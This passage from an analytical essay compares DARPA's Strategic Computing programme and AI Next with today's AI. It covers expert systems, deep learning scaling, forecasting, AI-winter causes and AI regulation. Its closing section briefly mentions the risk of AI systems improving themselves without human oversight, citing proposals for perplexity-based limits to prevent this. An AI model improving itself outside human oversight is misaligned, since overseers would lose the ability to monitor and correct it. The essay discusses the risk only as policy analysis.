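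The army had no use for the land vehicle, but the Good Science Project suggests it may have done more for the underlying technology than the other two applications combined, because it forced researchers to try their vision methods outdoors, which exposed the methods' weaknesses. Roland and Shiman think it held vision research back. Both views depend heavily on how much credit the land vehicle gets for Carnegie Mellon's Navlab. DARPA's annual budget for image understanding rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million when Strategic Computing began, which helped Carnegie Mellon, but the university made its best progress away from Martin Marietta's demonstrations.

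The navy's test room offers the most useful of these lessons, and an agency could copy it without a billion-dollar programme. An enthusiastic customer can quickly tell researchers whether a system is useful but, as the Pilot's Associate shows, cannot supply technology that doesn't exist yet.

### AI Next and DARPA's three waves

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing AI programmes (DARPA 2018). The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon plans to spend $2 billion* gives the period as five years. Strategic Computing cost about the same, adjusted for inflation, but over ten years.

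DARPA explained the AI Next campaign with a history of AI in three "waves". *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published on the website Technica Curiosa, had already used this history. The first wave, from the 1960s, was handcrafted knowledge, the rules that specialists supplied to expert systems. The second, from the 1990s, was machine learning, with programs that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. AI Next was meant to begin a third, in which machines would understand context, adapt to unfamiliar situations and explain their reasoning.

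DARPA presents the rule-based work of the 1980s as an early step rather than a failure. Its announcement calls the first wave "a critical step forward", though "fragile and limited". Its *AI Next Campaign* page describes expert systems as "quite successful", with tax-preparation software as the example, but says the cost of writing rules by hand restricted their use. This account is fair to expert systems in general but generous to Strategic Computing, whose planners knew about that cost and had promised to overcome it with generic systems.

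The three-wave account also gives Strategic Computing no credit for funding second-wave work while its official plan depended on rules. ALVINN and the speech recognisers, which learned from data, both came from projects the programme funded.

Neither the announcement nor the campaign page mentions Strategic Computing by name, and commentators at the time chose other comparisons. The Center for Public Integrity compared the budget with that of the Manhattan Project. Ron Brachman, a former manager of DARPA's AI programmes, also invoked that project, saying at the same conference that "some gigantic Manhattan Project" was probably needed to give a machine the competence of a three-year-old. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The out-there AI ideas designed to keep the US ahead of China*, referred only to DARPA's "long history of making early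 investments". A timeline that DARPA supplied for Fikes and Garvey's article comes closest, showing Strategic Computing and AI Next as two of six periods in the agency's AI work without comparing them.

Strategic Computing was a single plan in which each layer depended on the one below, whereas AI Next was a label for a portfolio of programmes (some 50, according to DARPA's *AI Next* timeline entry), most of which could fail without affecting the others. AI Next also paid for small exploratory projects, with grants of up to $1 million. Researchers were supposed to start within three months of a call for proposals and establish within 18 months of the award whether an idea was feasible. Strategic Computing had scheduled its breakthroughs up to ten years ahead.

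DARPA has published much less about what the campaign achieved. DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019) records that DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, told reporters in July 2019 that AI Next was "already bearing fruit", but the campaign was then less than a year old. DARPA renewed the exploratory projects that August and now lists the campaign as complete. The campaign page mostly describes plans. The most specific result it reports is an analogue method of running AI calculations that was 1,000 times faster and 1,000 times more power-efficient than advanced digital processors.

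Language models have since gained much of the flexibility that DARPA wanted from a third wave, mostly because private companies applied second-wave methods with far more data and computing power. AI Next's programmes had many other aims, so this doesn't make the campaign a failure. But because the $2 billion included existing programmes, an outsider can't easily tell what the campaign added.

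## Whether the comparison fits present-day AI

Some writers blame the failure of Strategic Computing's AI goals mainly on the state of the technology, and much less on DARPA's promises or planning. Gwern makes this case most fully in *ARPA and SCI*, arguing that an agency of DARPA's size can exploit a technology as it matures but can't make one work before it is ready. On this view, the AI goals would have failed even without the changes of manager and the political interference. If Gwern is right, the programme is a good guide to AI today only if today's methods are similarly immature.

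### Why faster computers did not rescue expert systems

DARPA's planners thought slow computers were holding expert systems back. They wanted several systems working together to run 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules a second, 15 times as many rules as existing systems held and at least 120 times the speed. The speed would come from new hardware, which was supposed to reach a billion calculations a second by 1992.

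Writing the rules was a separate problem. MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, had taken 20 person-years of work to reach 475 rules in the early 1970s. At that pace, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore needed much better tools for building expert systems. To get them, it initially budgeted $1.8 million for Teknowledge and $1.3 million for IntelliCorp, two small Californian companies that Edward Feigenbaum had helped found.

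Roland and Shiman call the specifications for IntelliCorp's tool "staggering". The tool had to organise knowledge from any field, reason about hypothetical situations, plan its own work and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them in one program, and IntelliCorp didn't manage to either. After the project's leader, Richard Fikes, left in 1987, each researcher concentrated on one part of the problem and nobody made the parts fit together. Teknowledge delivered its tool late and without some of what it had promised. Both companies went back to consulting and building custom systems for clients.

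Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, gradually lowered his expectations in print. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he wrote that the programme aimed for systems with 10,000 rules or more that ran at least a hundred times faster than before. In his revision for the 1992 edition, he made no predictions about speed and wrote that the field still lacked a theory of how to organise knowledge so that people could follow what a much larger system was doing. A year later he concluded that the expert systems of the time had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

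The faster hardware arrived, and Gwern gives several reasons why it made so little difference. The number of combinations of rules grew far faster than the number of rules, which soon used up the extra speed. Expert systems could manipulate symbols but had no good way of connecting them to images or sounds. And nobody found a practical way to write down everything that a human specialist knows. Roland and Shiman add that most AI programs of the period had to reason one step after another, which made it hard to divide the work among the parallel computers DARPA was paying for.

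Cyc, a project outside the programme, was an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan, began supporting it in the 1980s. According to Communications of the ACM, Cyc now has 30 million rules, a thousand times as many as DARPA's planners wanted, but it never became the general reasoning system that its founder, Doug Lenat, had in mind. This makes it hard to believe that Strategic Computing would have succeeded with a few more years or a few thousand more rules.

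Roland and Shiman explain the failure differently. They write that the programme "failed for want of connection", meaning that DARPA developed some good components but could not join them into a system. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long, and say that staff turnover alone was enough to disrupt such an ambitious plan. But they also ask how anyone could have integrated parts that might never exist, and conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed". This brings them close to Gwern's position. Better managers might have improved the land vehicle research, but they could not have connected a generic expert system that nobody knew how to build.

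### Deep learning and the use of computing power

Deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, trains large neural networks on examples, so nobody has to write the rules. The main difference Gwern sees from the 1980s is that deep learning benefits from scaling, which means giving the same method more computing power and data. A network for recognising images can learn something useful from a few hundred pictures, and it keeps improving as researchers increase the number to hundreds of millions or billions. The calculations also divide well among many processors.

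Gwern argues that one type of neural network now comes close to the universal problem-solving mechanism that Saul Amarel said did not exist, because it works for tasks as different as analysing images and translating languages.

Neural networks already existed in the 1980s, and the programme funded ALVINN, the network that steered Carnegie Mellon's research vehicle. Gwern cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who explained that neural networks didn't achieve more at the time because computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some technical details wrong. DARPA's planners were therefore right that AI needed far more computing power, but they greatly underestimated how much and intended to use it mainly on a method that could not benefit from it.

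Gwern wrote this in 2018, and the evidence has become stronger since. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), most of the techniques in modern AI draw on abilities that come from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, even though the techniques may look separate. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measures progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

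OpenAI has published this measure for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, so the figures may be a less accurate guide to progress on other tasks. Still, expert systems never had a comparable record of one basic method improving for years across a series of ever stronger models.

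More computing power explains only part of the recent growth in what AI models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that better algorithms have contributed most of it. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable anywhere, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Even so, a machine running at the billion calculations a second that DARPA wanted by 1992 would need about three billion years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

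On Kaplan's account, the present is a little more like 1983 than it would be if progress came simply from scaling. If progress depends heavily on better algorithms, it requires people (or AI systems) to keep having good ideas, which nobody can reliably schedule. The analogy with the Manhattan Project would also be weaker, because a government could not get general intelligence just by buying more chips. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new ideas.

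The important difference is that today's researchers use new ideas to improve a method that already works across many tasks, whereas Strategic Computing's researchers had to invent the generic expert system before they could improve it. Today's researchers can also measure each improvement. A slowdown in new algorithms would slow progress today, but developers would still have a working method.

### What one failed programme can tell a forecaster

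People who forecast AI timelines, or when AI will reach a given level, are often told to discount today's predictions because the field has been too optimistic before. Muehlhauser (2016) examined this argument in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. His account of the 1980s does not depend on Strategic Computing, but it affects how much forecasters should conclude from the programme.

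Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Other researchers were already much more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

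Excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that would make money by doing narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Hans Moravec made two and David Waltz, an AI researcher, made the third. All three predictions extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser warns that the collection's compilers may have missed forecasts from outside their social networks, so there were probably more than three.

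Strategic Computing's stated goal was machine intelligence, and Roland and Shiman say its planners envisaged machines that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". But its dated targets were much narrower, specifying how many rules a system should run, how many words it should recognise and how fast a vehicle should cross open country. DARPA set no date for a machine that could do everything a person can. The programme's failure therefore counts against its schedule for particular technologies, but is only weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

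Today's AI companies promise much more than Strategic Computing did. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM in February 2025, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected general-purpose superhuman intelligence within four or five years, and Elon Musk within one or two. These predictions resemble those of the 1960s more than they resemble DARPA's plan. Forecasters who want to know how often such predictions fail would learn more from I. J. Good than from Strategic Computing.

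One programme is not enough to estimate a failure rate, especially when writers cite it because it failed. Comparing the programme's parts is more informative. Roland and Shiman observe that expert systems and vision, the two AI technologies that had seemed most promising, were the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition, which DARPA had largely given up on a few years earlier, did well.

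Expert systems had looked promising because a few did valuable work, but those successes did not show that a system with ten times as many rules would still be manageable. Forecasters should probably give less weight to impressive examples and more to whether a method keeps improving on larger and messier problems. By that standard, deep learning in 2026 has a far better record than expert systems had in 1983. Forecasters still can't tell from this record when AI will match people at most work, because nobody knows how accurately a model would have to predict text to do so.

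### Private money and the causes of the AI winter

Strategic Computing spent an average of about $100 million a year. According to a 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, OpenAI reportedly spent more than that on training GPT-4 alone, and people in the industry expected each next-generation model to cost more than $1 billion to develop. Prices have more than doubled since the 1980s, but even after adjusting for that, one company can now spend an amount comparable to a large part of the programme's ten-year budget on one model. The column also reports that most AI funding now comes from investors, whereas in the twentieth century most of it came from governments.

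Whether this makes another AI winter more or less likely depends on what caused the last one. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh, who wrote both columns, calls the 1980s boom a "government-funded AI bubble". Public money helped to start it, and DARPA's support lent the field credibility. But Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook, according to which the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Strategic Computing's AI research budget was only about $20 million a year in the mid-1980s, so much of the money must have come from companies and their investors.

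The failure of the expert-systems market therefore looks like a more important cause. Customers who bought programs to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules, when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Haigh contrasts this with relational databases, which also began as a disputed idea and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. But companies could use these databases for ordinary corporate data, and sellers such as Oracle became very successful.

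Early savings did not prevent the collapse. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. Other companies bought the software because of figures like these, but many could not repeat the results.

Roland and Shiman also say that the industry's start-ups could not deliver products as quickly as investors expected, and that cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many AI programs ran.

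Federal budget cuts probably mattered less, since in 1986 they took only a small amount from the programme's AI research. James Hendler, an AI researcher whose explanation appears in Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, stresses an earlier decline in American government funding, during the 1970s. Hendler thinks the decline took five to ten years to have an effect because projects with approved funding continued. That is hard to reconcile with the growth of Strategic Computing, which by the mid-1980s was raising DARPA's annual support for AI from $14 million to $44 million and should have offset much of the earlier loss. Hendler's other two causes are more convincing. He points to the arrival of cheap hardware and says that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that worked and turned to subjects where they had made less progress.

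Some of these causes are less likely to recur. A cut in federal research spending would hurt universities, but it would not by itself stop companies that rely on private capital. The staffing problem is also smaller. Haigh notes that programmers can now add deep learning to their products through services and code libraries, with only a vague idea of how the models work. Large technology companies also use AI throughout their products, whereas AI was rarely used outside the laboratory in the twentieth century.

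Disappointed investors are a more serious possibility. Haigh argues in a 2025 column that they will lose money even if the technology succeeds, because investors in the most fashionable industries usually lose money. Railways transformed the United States, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and J. P. Morgan later bought up struggling lines cheaply. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000 and has since fallen out of the top 50, even though its sales and profits have grown.

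The column's evidence on business returns supports the same conclusion. In early 2025 few companies, if any, could show major cost savings from generative AI, and the clearest productivity gains were in programming. That evidence is now almost two years old, and returns may have improved since.

Haigh's doubts about the technology itself now look much weaker. They were based partly on the ChatGPT of the time wrongly answering all six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

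Rapid technical progress does not rule out a financial crash, because a company can build a good model and still earn too little to repay its investors. A crash could bankrupt developers and delay the most expensive training runs. But the AI winter of the late 1980s lasted so long partly because the leading method had reached its limits as the money ran out. If investors withdrew now, the models would still work, and surviving companies could keep using and improving them, much as trains kept running on the railway lines that J. P. Morgan bought.

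### Public research and the control of private AI

In 1983 Congress had to decide whether to pay for machine intelligence. The main American AI bills of 2026 are about how far the government should control systems that private companies are already building. Strategic Computing is much more relevant to decisions about funding, including proposals for a publicly funded Manhattan Project for AI, than to decisions about government control.

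Taxpayers lose money when developers exaggerate what a publicly funded system will do, but investors bear most of the loss when the system is privately funded. If the private developers' claims are exaggerated, a law against dangerous capabilities may also have little to restrict. A legislator who learned from Strategic Computing only to distrust ambitious claims about AI might see no need for such a law, and would be badly prepared if the claims proved true.

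The problem facing AI developers has changed a great deal since Strategic Computing. Pachocki suggests that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity, and agree not to pass each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. He and Kaplan both want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. DARPA's managers, by contrast, worried that their machines would not improve fast enough to satisfy Congress.

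Questions of control did come up in the 1980s. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility asked who would write the rules for a robot tank, but its members were objecting to weapons the government was commissioning. They could ask Congress to refuse the funding, which is not an option with privately funded AI.

Anyone setting such limits could still learn from the land vehicle, whose engineers worked more to pass demonstrations than to improve machine vision. Kaplan similarly objects to perplexity because developers could easily manipulate it and it misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, so a company could stay under the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
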